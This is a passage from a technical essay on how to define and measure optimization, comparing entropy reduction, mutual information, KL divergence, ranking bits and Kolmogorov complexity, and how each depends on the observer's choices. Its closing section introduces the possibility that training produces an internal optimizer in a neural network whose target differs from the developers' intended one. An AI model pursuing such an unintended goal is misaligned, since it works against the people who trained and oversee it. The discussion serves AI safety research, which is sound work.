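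Whether the ball should count as an optimizing system is the old dispute over whether a fall in entropy without a controller is optimization. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished note on defining optimization, calls Flint's definition "way too lenient" for including the ball. It proposes basing a definition on system constraints that guarantee a sufficiently good state after a given time. But this condition alone doesn't exclude the ball either, because placing it anywhere in the valley guarantees that it will reach the bottom. The note suggests that a second level of constraints may be necessary.

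The reviewer of Flint's essay raised two further objections. The first was that Flint's definition doesn't allow for degrees of optimization, as Yudkowsky's measure does, because a system either reaches a target set or doesn't. The second was that it leaves out learning, which the reviewer considered essential to agents. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a bacterium spreading an infection may be a good optimizer in only one kind of world. The reviewer thought this mattered for AI risk because a definition of dangerous optimization that left out learning would also cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions.

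### Measuring "small" and "broad"

Flint's definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but he doesn't say how to measure their sizes. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* doesn't settle this either. It considers counting the patterns in a set, counting their live cells, measuring the smallest rectangle that contains those cells, and using the length of the shortest program that describes the set, but none of these seemed clearly correct.

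The choice of measure can change the result greatly. In Flint's square-root program, the guesses that lead to √2 make up about 0.8% of the numbers a standard 64-bit format can store. Measured by length along the number line, they make up less than one part in 10³⁰⁷ of the format's range, because stored numbers are packed much more densely near zero. For the tray of coins, counting the possible numbers of heads instead of the arrangements raises log₂(B/T) from 0.003 bits to 1.7 bits, so the same shaking looks like a much stronger optimizer.

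## How the description of states changes the number

The shaken tray of coins looked like a stronger optimizer when we described its states by the number of heads instead of the arrangement of the coins. Entropy reduction has the same problem, because the same move on a small system can lower the entropy, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on which details of the state we record.

### One move, three answers

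Suppose a cart can be at any of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7 from left to right, and a machine moves it as follows:

| From | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

No two positions lead to the same place, so the move is reversible. If the cart is equally likely to start at 0, 2, 4 or 6, it is equally likely to end at 0, 1, 2 or 3.

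| What we record | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd or even | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Writing the positions in binary shows why. The move puts the last digit at the front, so 110 (position 6) becomes 011 (position 3). At the start, we know that the last digit is 0, and the other two are random. At the end, we know that the first digit is 0, and the other two are random. The half depends only on the first digit, so it goes from random to known, while whether the position is odd or even depends only on the last digit and goes from known to random.

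Coarse-graining can also hide the information a controller uses. Suppose all eight positions are equally likely, and a controller checks whether the cart's position is odd or even. If it is even, the controller makes the move in the table. If it is odd, the controller makes the same move and then shifts the cart four places into the other half. Either way, the cart ends in the left half.

If we record only the half, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. Knowing whether the position is odd or even doesn't help anyone guess the half, so I(X;C) is zero. The blind maximum is also zero, because each action sends two of the four positions in each half to the left half and two to the right. The controller therefore seems to violate the Touchette–Lloyd bound. The violation disappears if X is the exact position, because the entropy then falls from 3 bits to 2 and the controller uses 1 bit of information.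 X has to include what the controller senses, as with the cart that someone pushed.

### Entropy reduction needs something left out

The laws of classical mechanics resemble the rule for the cart. The state of a mechanical system is a point in phase space, which has a dimension for each position and momentum. By Liouville's theorem, a set of states may change shape as a closed system evolves, but its volume in phase space stays the same. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* that the entropy of the full probability distribution therefore never changes.

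This is *fine-grained* entropy. *Coarse-grained* entropy, which is calculated by dividing phase space into cells and recording only which cell the system is in, usually rises over time even without noise. Touchette and Lloyd attribute the rise to the cells' limited resolution, which blurs the separation of trajectories that start close together.

In a closed system, entropy can fall only in a description that leaves something out. For example, a lens can focus a beam of particles into a spot a quarter as wide, which removes two bits of entropy from their sideways positions. But their sideways momenta then cover a range four times as wide, which adds two bits.

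The world-saving switch in *Measuring Optimization Power*, whose one bit of entropy goes into a photon of waste heat, works the same way. Suppose the photon has two possible states and we know which one it starts in. Turning the switch on then records its old setting in the photon's state, and the pair still has one bit of entropy in total. Yudkowsky counts this as a gain, but someone who needed the photon in a known state for an experiment would count it as a loss.

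Optimization can be possible even for someone with preferences about every detail of a system. The switch and the photon have four joint states, two of which are possible at the start. A reversible operation can turn those two into the best two of the four, though it can't turn both into the single best one. So Yudkowsky seems to go too far in arguing that the second law would make optimization impossible if our preferences didn't separate the variables we care about from the rest. His argument works when all the joint states are equally likely at the start, because then no reversible operation changes their probabilities.

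Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, lists the ways an optimizer can lower the entropy of part of the world without lowering the total. It can release heat into its surroundings, move the uncertainty into its own memory, or use information it already has.

The bit that a controller can keep or flip shows how the last two are related. At first, the bit has one bit of entropy and the controller's memory is blank. After the controller reads the bit, each has one bit of entropy, but the pair also has only one because they are copies of each other. After the controller sets the bit to 0, the memory still has one bit of entropy. If we start counting before the controller reads the bit, the uncertainty has moved from the bit into the memory. If we start counting afterward, the bit's entropy falls without a rise anywhere else, because the mutual information between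 the bit and the memory disappears.

### Measuring a square by its side or its area

For continuous variables, the entropy reduction also depends on the scale we use to measure the state, a choice that discrete states don't have. Suppose the side of a square is equally likely to be any length up to 16 mm, and a machine shrinks every side to a quarter of its length. The sides then cover a range a quarter as wide, so the entropy falls by 2 bits. But the areas shrink sixteenfold, so if we describe the squares by area, the entropy falls by 4 bits. If we use the logarithm of the side, the machine subtracts the same constant from every value, so the entropy doesn't change.

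The entropy reduction from the earplugs that let through a tenth of the sound pressure is ambiguous in the same way. It was 3.32 bits when the state was the pressure. If the state is instead the sound level in decibels, which are logarithmic, the earplugs lower every sound by 20 decibels, so the entropy doesn't change.

Touchette and Lloyd point out that the entropy of a continuous variable is minus infinity when we know its value exactly. They avoid this by dividing the variable's range into cells of a fixed width. For the sides of the squares, the cell width has the following effect.

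| Cell width (mm) | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the cells are narrow, halving their width adds one bit to the entropy both before and after optimization, so the reduction stays the same. A fixed resolution keeps the entropy finite and sets the point beyond which narrowing the range of states no longer lowers it. We still have to choose whether the cells are equal in length or in area. If each cell covers 1 mm², the first cell contains every square with sides up to 1 mm, while squares with sides from 15 to 16 mm fill 31 cells.

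Subtracting the blind maximum doesn't always help. Suppose another machine cuts 100 mm off every side. Sides between 100 and 101 mm end up between 0 and 1 mm, so the range of lengths stays 1 mm wide and the entropy is unchanged. But the range of areas narrows from 201 mm² to 1 mm², and with very fine cells the entropy falls by 8.1 bits. This drop grows without limit as the starting range of sides gets narrower. The blind maximum for this machine is therefore zero in lengths and infinite in areas, and an infinite maximum makes the Touchette–Lloyd bound useless.

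Mechanics offers a way to choose the cells because, as Daniel C notes, Liouville's theorem makes volume in phase space a natural measure of their size. But the fine-grained entropy of a closed system never changes under this measure, so we still have to decide which details to leave out.

### Why mutual information is more stable

Relabelling the states invertibly doesn't change I(X;C), because it depends only on which actions go with which states and how often. If a sensor reports which quarter of the range a square's side length is in, it supplies 2 bits whether the state is recorded as the side length, the area or the logarithm of either.

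I(X;C) doesn't need a fixed resolution either. In the earlier example of the proportional controller with Gaussian noise, smaller cells would raise H(X) without limit, but I(X;C) would approach 2 bits when P is 15 times N.

Coarse-graining X can lower the mutual information but never raise it. The controller that checked whether the cart's position was odd or even used 1 bit of information about the exact position and none about which half the cart was in. Coarse-graining can either raise or lower the entropy reduction, as the first example showed.

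I(X;C) is therefore the less observer-dependent of the two measures, but it still depends on the starting distribution. The faulty sensor supplied 0.53 bits when the initial bit was 50/50 and only 0.21 bits when it was 90/10.

The number also depends on which variables count as X and C. Touchette and Lloyd simplify their model by merging the sensor and the actuator, the part that acts on the system, into a single controller C. In a real thermostat, the two can carry different amounts of information. A sensor that distinguishes 16 equally likely temperatures takes in 4 bits, but if the thermostat can only turn a heater on or off, its action carries at most 1 bit. The choice of boundary between controller and system, which changed the thermostat's excess reduction, also affects this number.

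### Bits lost over a distance

Wentworth has used another measure, the KL divergence of the actual outcomes from a reference distribution, such as the default distribution. Like mutual information, KL divergence doesn't change under invertible relabelling. If the reference is the original distribution of squares, the divergence of the shrunken squares is 2 bits whether we describe them by side, area or logarithm.

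He proved that this number never increases along the causal chain from an optimizer's actions to their distant effects. The proof uses the same steps as that of the earlier bound on the probability of success. If link A leads directly to link B, and B responds to A in the same way in the actual and reference cases, then the divergence for A and B together equals the divergence for A alone. Discarding A can't increase the divergence, so the divergence for B is no larger than the divergence for A.

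For example, suppose a controller always sends the command 101, and the reference is a random three-digit binary command. The command scores 3 bits when it is sent. If a relay flips each digit one time in ten, the command that leaves the relay scores 1.59 bits. After a second identical relay, it scores 0.96 bits. The same controller can thus score about three times as much before the relays as after them, so any figure should be reported with the place of measurement.

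Coarse-graining, or grouping states into classes, has the same effect as adding another link to the chain, so it can lower this score but not raise it. But entropy reduction can increase along the chain. If the last relay turned every command into 000, the entropy would fall to zero, but the divergence would also be zero because the random commands would become 000 too.

The theorem also limits how much optimization a person can be credited with for starting a process that has large effects. Suppose somebody sends a 1,000-bit program to a server, and the program transforms the world. If the reference is a random string of 1,000 bits, the sender is credited with at most 1,000 bits of optimization, however large the transformation. If the reference is to send nothing, the message has infinite divergence and the theorem sets no limit. So although this measure doesn't require a choice of coordinates,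 it still depends on which default is used as the reference.

### Whether physics supplies a natural description

Physicists have long had to choose a coarse-graining to define the entropy of a gas. They usually count both the uncertainty about the class and the number of detailed states within it. *Observational entropy* does this by adding the average logarithm of that number to the entropy of the class. For example, suppose we record only the number of heads on a tray of 100 coins. If the tray goes from 100 heads to exactly 50, the class is certain both times, so the entropy of the class stays at zero. But 50 heads can occur in about 10²⁹ ways, so the observational entropy rises from 0 to 96 bits.

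According to *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version* (2019), dividing the classes more finely never raises the observational entropy. In the cart example, where the classes are equally large, the observational entropy changes by the same amounts as before. It falls by one bit when the classes are the two halves and rises by one bit when they are odd and even.

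In thermodynamics, the choice of classes isn't arbitrary. *A brief introduction to observational entropy* (2020) concludes that the classes depend mainly on a system's energy function and its other conserved quantities, and so come from the system rather than the observer. *First and Second Law of Quantum Thermodynamics* (2020) also concludes that the physical set-up often determines which variables to use, but adds that measurement precision determines how coarse the classes are.

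Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to define which states look the same on a large scale, but they argue that the choice matters less as the number of particles grows. This is reasonable for a gas. Warming a sealed room of 50 cubic metres from 12 to 20 °C raises the entropy of its air by roughly 10²⁶ bits, while measuring its energy a thousand times more finely would change the entropy by only about ten bits.

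But the thermostat removed only four bits of uncertainty about a room that could start at any of 16 temperatures, so a difference of ten bits would matter a lot. Thermodynamic entropy also doesn't measure what the thermostat achieves. The air's entropy rises when the thermostat warms the room and falls when it cools the room, although the thermostat controls the temperature equally well in both cases.

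*Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility* (Wallace, 2023) ties the coarse-graining to what an agent can control. An agent that can change only the volume and energy of a gas has no use for the positions of individual molecules. The rule that entropy never decreases then holds only relative to a coarse-graining, and an agent with finer control can violate it. Other forms of the second law, such as the rule that no cyclic process can turn heat entirely into work, hold no matter how fine the agent's control is.

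This gives the coarse-graining a physical basis, but that basis depends on the controller. An agent that could steer individual molecules would need a different description from an agent that could only push a piston. Their entropy reductions would then refer to different sets of states, making it hard to compare the agents by those reductions.

### Descriptions that predict well

Another approach is to choose the description that best predicts its own future. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore start from the quantities an observer chooses to measure and group together all measurement histories that lead to the same predictions. These classes, which they call causal states, are the coarsest ones that keep all the information useful for predicting those quantities. Causal states depend on both the system's dynamics and the choice of quantities.

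One example is a cubic centimetre of argon. Specifying its internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the positions and velocities of all its atoms takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, of which only half help to predict the positions and velocities a nanosecond later. The energy is therefore the better description when judged by the fraction of bits that help with prediction.

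For the cart, however, the method removes the entropy reduction altogether. Suppose the machine keeps repeating its move and we want to predict which half the cart will be in after each one. Each move brings a different binary digit to the front, so predicting the next three results takes all three digits. The causal states are therefore the eight exact positions, and their entropy doesn't change. Predicting whether the position will be odd or even, instead of which half it will be in, gives the same result.

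The same thing happens in any finite closed system that keeps repeating one reversible move. The move only rearranges the classes of states that have the same future observations. Two states in the same class still have the same future after a move, and a move can't merge two classes because the system eventually returns to where it started and every observation recurs.

*Generalized Stat Mech* supports this with a general version of the second law for classes that evolve deterministically, meaning that the present class determines the next one. All the states in a class then move into the same next class. If the underlying move is reversible, no two states can merge, so the new class must be at least as large as the old one. The two halves of the track don't evolve deterministically, because a cart at 0 stays in the left half and a cart at 1 moves to the right half. The fall of one bit was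 possible only because the cart's current half doesn't determine its next one.

Shalizi and Moore think prediction still leaves the observer with an initial choice, because "Nature has no preferred questions". Local densities and overall averages can both describe a fluid well, for example, but they help answer different questions.

*Natural Latents* (2025) looks for variables that different predictors would have in common. A natural latent accounts for all the dependence between the parts of a system, and we can work it out from separate parts. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is roughly one. Once we know it, a measurement in one corner tells us little more about the opposite corner, and we can measure it with a thermometer in either corner. If two agents make the same predictions about the parts, the theory guarantees that they can translate their natural latents into each other's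 terms.

Some systems have no useful variable that we can work out from each part of the state separately. When the cart is equally likely to start at 0, 2, 4 or 6, the binary digits of its position are independent, so we can work out only a constant from each digit separately. A constant gives no reason to describe the position by halves rather than by odd and even.

Even when two agents find the same natural latent, they may describe it with different variables. One might describe a gas by the average energy of its molecules and another by their typical speed. Each number determines the other, so the agents would agree on I(X;C). But if a controller reduces every possible speed to a quarter of its value, it reduces the energy to a sixteenth, and the agents would again disagree about the entropy reduction. The agent using speed would calculate two bits, and the agent using energy would calculate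 four.

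## Whether the observer's choices can be removed

The two agents who described a gas by speed and by energy got different numbers, but neither made a mistake. If each said which variable they had used, the other could check the figure. People who want an "observer-independent" measure of optimization may mean any of three things:

- **Choice-free:** nobody has to choose anything in order to calculate the number.
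- **Reproducible:** observers have to make choices, but those who state the same choices get the same number.
- **Forced:** there are choices to make, but the system itself leaves only one reasonable option.

Every measure so far depends on choices the observer makes. The measures are all reproducible, at least in principle, so the harder question is how many of those choices the system determines.

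| Measure | What an observer has to choose | What might force the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction | Starting distribution, description of the state | Recorded frequencies; conserved quantities, for a gas |
| Information used | Starting distribution, which variables count as X and C | Recorded frequencies; the controller's hardware |
| Excess reduction | Description of the state, controller's boundary, possible starting states | The dynamics, in part |
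| Ranking bits | Ranking of outcomes, default distribution | An experiment without the optimizer, for the default |
| Size of basin over size of target set | Target set, disturbances, measure of size | The dynamics, in part |

Information used is the measure that depends least on the observer's choices. If a thermostat has one sensor and one switch, and we log both for a year, the recorded frequencies determine I(X;C) for that thermostat in that house. Ranking bits are much harder to determine without relying on the observer's choices.

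### What would have happened without the optimizer

An outcome is improbable only to someone who doesn't already know that it will happen. The reader who complained that understanding an agent makes its results look less optimized concluded from this that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything.

MacDermott replied with the example of the tidying robot. Its 11 bits come from comparing the room with the robot to the room without it, not from uncertainty about the robot, so a person who knows exactly what it will do still gets 11 bits. Anyone who dislikes imaginary worlds can run a controlled experiment by recording what happens to a messy room with the robot in it, then setting up the room the same way and recording what happens without the robot.

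This answers the objection as stated, but an observer with complete knowledge still couldn't get a score of 11 bits. They would know whether the room would end up tidy without the robot, so the default probability of a tidy room would be either 0 or 1, and the robot would score either infinity or zero. To get 11 bits, we need a collection of rooms that differ in ways we don't track, one in 2,048 of which ends up tidy by itself. If we sample homes where a flatmate tidies up half the time, the same robot scores 1 bit. The experiment therefore makes the number reproducible, as long as the experimenters say which rooms they sampled. However, it takes roughly 200,000 runs without the robot to estimate a probability of 1/2,048 to within about 10%.

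The experimenters also have to know what to take out of the room. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, explains why this is a problem using Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. To score the friend, we might use a driver who turns at random as the default. If there are ten junctions with three options at each, and only one route works, the friend scores 15.8 bits.

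But the passenger expects to arrive on time whichever way the friend turns, so under those beliefs the score is close to zero. To get the random driver, the passenger has to forget the friend's competence while remembering the car, the streets and the airport. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would need an "agency detector", because we have to identify the boundaries of an agent before we can selectively forget it. If so, we could use ranking bits to confirm that something is an agent, but not to find one.

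Altair finds this less worrying. Sometimes the observer doesn't have to forget anything. A walker who expects a forest at the top of a hill and finds a grid of suburban houses already had a default without builders in it. To judge a friend's competence, we can use a typical person as the default. Altair also suggests a general default, the average over every trajectory the system could follow. This average includes the optimizer's own trajectory, which hardly affects it unless most of the others do equally well. He accepts that the average needs probabilities for the trajectories, and thinks optimization only has meaning relative to some such expectation.

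Altair's *Introduction to optimization* shows how much freedom this leaves. In one example, clouds hide a planet's surface, and space probes that land there roll to the bottoms of craters. If the crater floors cover a thousandth of the surface, reaching one counts as about ten bits of optimization to someone who expects probes to stay where they land, but almost none to someone with a map, who knows that things roll downhill. For a rocket that carries samples back to Earth, Altair considers three default distributions, which spread the probability over the whole volume of space containing both planets, over all outcomes that release the fuel's energy, or over all orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. He concludes that there isn't always "a clear, objective way to measure optimization".

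People often use their own abilities as the default without noticing. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, a solution that is obvious to a human seems to involve little optimization, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave this as one reason people said AI had made no progress.

The shuffled controller is a better candidate for a forced default, because we can calculate it from a log of what the controller did. For the robot, we could record its movements on many days and replay each day's movements on another day, without having to imagine what would happen if the robot weren't there. But we have to know that the robot's movements are the actions, so we have already drawn Demski's circle.

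Demski acknowledges that Flint's definition avoids the circularity by using the dynamics of the whole system. The definition relies instead on disturbances that may never happen, and Demski doubts that we can learn much about real AI systems from them.

### Any outcome can be the target

The choice of target is also a problem, because any outcome gets a high score if we declare afterwards that it was the target, as with the 30 coin tosses. If the state is continuous, the score is infinite. *Defining optimization* doesn't regard this as a serious threat, but says a good definition has to clear it up.

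Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) compares the problem to a familiar one in probability theory. A fair coin is as likely to give 20 heads in a row as any other particular sequence of 20 tosses, yet 20 heads make us suspect the coin. Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads. A fair coin gives 20 heads about once in a million tries, so after seeing 20 heads, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the coin is one that always lands heads.

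A coin rigged to produce some random-looking sequence would explain that sequence just as well. But there are about a million sequences of 20 tosses, so even if one coin in 10,000 is rigged for some sequence, only one in ten billion is rigged for this one. Seeing the sequence therefore leaves the odds against a rigged coin unchanged, at about 10,000 to 1. Similarly, a goal made up to fit the outcome was very improbable beforehand, which cancels the credit for reaching it.

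Yudkowsky's remedy does the same accounting in bits, by including the length of the goal's description. Suppose a cart on a track with 16 positions ends at position 3 in each of ten runs. Listing the final positions takes 4 bits per run, or 40 bits. Alternatively, we could use, say, 10 bits to state that something reliably steers the cart to one place and 4 bits to name the place. This message is 14 bits long, 26 bits shorter than the list. If the cart misses in one run, describing the exception takes more bits, but the message is still about 17 bits shorter than the list.

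After a single run, the plain list takes only 4 bits, so mentioning a goal makes the message longer and we give the cart no credit. From the fourth run on, mentioning the goal makes the message shorter. If the cart ends somewhere different each time, we have to name a new target for every run, and the message never gets shorter than the plain list. Yudkowsky describes this in terms of costs and revenue. The costs are the evidence we use to support the hypothesis that there is an optimizer and to infer its goal and power. The revenue is the remaining evidence, which these inferences should explain or predict. We make "an epistemic profit" only if the revenue exceeds the costs.

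This gets rid of targets that somebody makes up afterwards, but the observer still chooses what to compare the message with and what language to write it in. We have to compare it with the best description that doesn't mention a goal, and "the cart always ends at 3" is at least as short as the message, just as "the coin always comes up heads" was. The 10 bits also depend on the language, though this matters less as the evidence grows. After 1,000 runs, the message saves 3,986 bits over the plain list, and a language that needs ten more bits changes this by a quarter of a per cent.

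### The shortest program that produces a state

A natural way to fix the language is to use computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses nearly always have a complexity of about a million bits. The first million binary digits of π look random but have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them.

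Altair recommends this as the test for special-looking outcomes. In a comment he goes further, suggesting that a system is being objectively optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, though he says he is still working out the mathematics. In his example, an ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone believes about either.

Complexity does remove one way the measure depends on the observer. Entropy is calculated from a probability distribution, which depends on what the observer knows. When the password lock resets its 1,000-bit string to zeros, an observer who has already read the string therefore measures no drop in entropy. But a typical string of that length has a complexity of about 1,000 bits whoever has read it, and 1,000 zeros have very little, so observers who have and haven't read the string can agree on a drop of nearly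 1,000 bits. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) cites a proof that the average complexity of states drawn from a distribution equals the distribution's entropy, up to a constant, if the programs can consult the distribution without adding to their length.

But complexity, like entropy, doesn't depend on the goal. A string of ones is as simple as a string of zeros, whichever one the controller is aiming for. A puddle becomes simpler when it freezes overnight, without any controller, and someone who copies a film onto a blank disk achieves their goal by making the disk more complex.

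Altair gives a reason to expect simple targets. If an optimizer contains a representation of its goal, that representation must be much smaller than the state of the whole system, because the optimizer is only part of the system. In the film example, we should therefore count the original disk too. Copying the film onto a disk of random data then halves the total complexity, because the second disk becomes redundant. Copying it onto a blank disk hardly changes the total, although the copying is just as successful.

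Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that, "under certain circumstances", the best solutions to a problem are more likely than others to be simple. This supports using simplicity as evidence of optimization, not as its definition. Altair's sequel, *Draft: Inferring minimizers*, is about how to apply complexity to a system's trajectory. It breaks off after distinguishing orderings with a least element, such as the integers ranked by absolute value, from those without one. The distinction matters because success is a very simple state if the goal is to get a number as close to zero as possible, but success usually makes the state more complex if a larger number is always better. Larger numbers generally take longer programs to print.

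### Which computer, and which cells

K(x) depends on the computer, but for any two universal computers it differs by at most the length of an interpreter, a program that lets one of them run the other's programs. Ebtekar and Hutter make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of 12 gibibytes for this length, or about 100 billion bits, which is much larger than any practical interpreter they know of. In thermodynamic units this is less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. That is negligible for a room full of air, whose entropy rose by 10²⁶ bits when it warmed by eight degrees, but it is far more than the four bits the thermostat removed or the 1,000 the lock removed. A computer with the lock's original string built in could print it with one short instruction, so on that computer the reset would lower the complexity by almost nothing.

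Ebtekar and Hutter would exclude such a computer as unrealistic. They imagine a microscopic machine that reads and writes a long tape and is too small to have much data built in. The laws of nature may then determine which strings are simple, which would leave the observer no choice of computer. They leave a rigorous argument for future work.

Estimates of complexity are also hard to reproduce in practice. A short program that prints a string proves that the string is simple, but no general method can prove that there isn't a shorter one. Given the first million binary digits of π, an observer who doesn't recognize them might report a complexity of a million bits, while another reports a few hundred.

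Complexity does not remove probability either. Baez (2023) explains in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* that complexity is a special case of entropy, up to a bounded error. If we feed a suitable universal computer a program made of coin tosses, the probability that it prints x is roughly 2 to the power −K(x), where K(x) is the complexity of x. So K(x) is still roughly minus the logarithm of a probability, but that probability comes from a computer instead of an observer's beliefs.

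To apply complexity to a physical system, we still need to coarse-grain it, because the complexity of the exact state hardly changes, much like fine-grained entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter follow an earlier definition by Gács, which divides the system's possible states into cells:

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x)

Here x is the cell that the system is in, and π(x) is the cell's volume in phase space. Their theorems require the cells to be *Markovian*, which means that once we know the present cell, knowing earlier cells doesn't help us predict what comes next. Left and right halves are not Markovian for the cart whose move put the last binary digit first, because its position repeats every three moves. For Markovian cells, they prove a version of the second law in which the entropy of a single isolated system seldom falls, and then only slightly. They report that it is still an open problem to say when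 cells are approximately Markovian. The dynamics therefore rule out some choices of cells but don't determine a unique one.

Daniel C, who works with Ebtekar, argues that this makes the capacity to optimize independent of the observer. The argument uses Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts the molecules of a gas and has to record what it observes. Suppose its memory holds 1,000 bits, of which 600 are in use and 400 are free. If the record just repeats 01, the demon can replace it with a short program and free nearly all of its memory. How much it can free doesn't depend on what an onlooker believes. If the onlooker learns what is in the memory, that change in belief is also a physical change, because the onlooker's brain now contains information that somebody could use to clear the memory.

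This seems right about capacity in principle, though finding the short program might take impossibly long. But capacity doesn't measure how strongly a demon steers, because a demon with an empty memory has the same capacity whether it goes on to sort the gas or opens its door at random.

### Four premises about agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no such repair could be complete. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they take four conditions for it from earlier philosophical work. They argue that each condition depends on a commitment somebody has to make first, and that these commitments together form a reference frame.

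**Individuality.** An agent needs a boundary, and several are usually plausible. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a learning program that uses a neural network, we could include the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can depend on which we choose. This premise is hard to dispute, because the thermostat's excess reduction fell from four bits to zero when we counted it as part of the room.

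Agents can be distinguished from other objects by whether they are the source of their own movement. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. A method published in 2023 can find agents in a causal model, but the result depends on which variables the model contains. Information measures likewise depend on the choice of X and C.

Every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. We therefore need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. One such principle is to count the length of a goal's description against it. This rules out both examples, because neither goal helps anyone predict anything that a plain description doesn't. Abel and colleagues would answer that choosing this principle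 is itself a commitment.

**Adaptivity.** A fixed rule that maps each input to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change. This premise seems the weakest, because it may only show that "adaptive" has two meanings. I(X;C) measures the first, and one can use it without deciding which meaning is correct.

Abel and colleagues call the observer's choices arbitrary. Their examples show that different frames give different answers, but not that every frame is equally good. Their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention the option of picking the one that predicts or explains best.

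Other writers look for the perspective inside the agent. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, treats agents as real relative to a perspective, but not an external one. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) favours defining agency by how a system initiates its own actions rather than by the stance an observer takes. If an approach like this worked, the system would determine some of the choices otherwise left to the observer.

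### Mice, cheese and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by criticizing particular measures, including the one by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, which gave 0.28 bits to a mouse that moved towards its cheese 80% of the time.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese. All behaviour is then equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks the same as one wandering about. The measure gives zero, but zero is also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally directed towards cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the result depends on whether we model the mouse as affecting the outcome. These cases show that behaviour can't always reveal what an animal wants, but zero is still the right value for optimization power when nothing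 the mouse does makes a difference.

Their argument about the granularity of goals is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. The choice of goal changes the number of ranking bits. Between equal players in a best-of-three match, winning counts for 1 bit and winning in straight sets counts for 2. Further tests, such as swapping the cheese for another food, can separate some of these goals, but we can always add a detail to the goal that no test has covered yet.

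They also consider two mice that each respond to what the other will do. Calculating the best behaviour then becomes intractable as the possible decisions multiply. This makes the number hard to find, but it doesn't make the number depend on who finds it, and they themselves warn that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

Looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter for them either. Different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To test whether goals leave a recognizable trace, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that no trace exists, because another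 obvious way to identify a network's task is to run it on both and see which it does better.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe the fit between a system and the model used to study it. They accept that the measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their conclusion rules out a measure free of the observer's choices, but a measure can still be reproducible, because the fit between a given model and a given mouse doesn't depend on who measures it.

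### The comparison with velocity

Velocity depends on a frame of reference too, but it can still be measured. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both numbers are correct, and anyone who knows the speed of the train can convert one into the other. So optimization's dependence on a frame doesn't imply that it can't be measured at all.

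But velocity has two advantages that measures of optimization lack. First, it is simple to convert between frames. If we know that the robot scored 11 bits in one set of rooms, we can't calculate its score in another set without finding out how often those rooms become tidy by themselves. Second, the difference between two passengers' velocities is the same in both frames, while the difference between two optimization scores can change with the default distribution. Suppose one controller reaches an outcome in the top quarter under some default distribution and another reaches one in the top sixteenth. They score 2 and 4 bits. Under a different default, outcomes at least as good as theirs might have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3, which gives 1 and 1.58 bits and shrinks the gap from 2 bits to 0.58.

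Changing the default cannot reverse the order of the two scores. Every outcome at least as good as the better one is also at least as good as the worse one, so the better outcome never gets fewer bits. But that order comes from the ranking, which observers have to supply before they can count any bits.

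## Looking for optimizers inside trained AI systems

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights until it scores well, but they don't choose the method it uses. The network may learn a collection of habits, or it may learn to search for actions that lead to some outcome. If it learns to search, then one optimizer (the training process) has produced another, whose target may differ from the one the developers intended.

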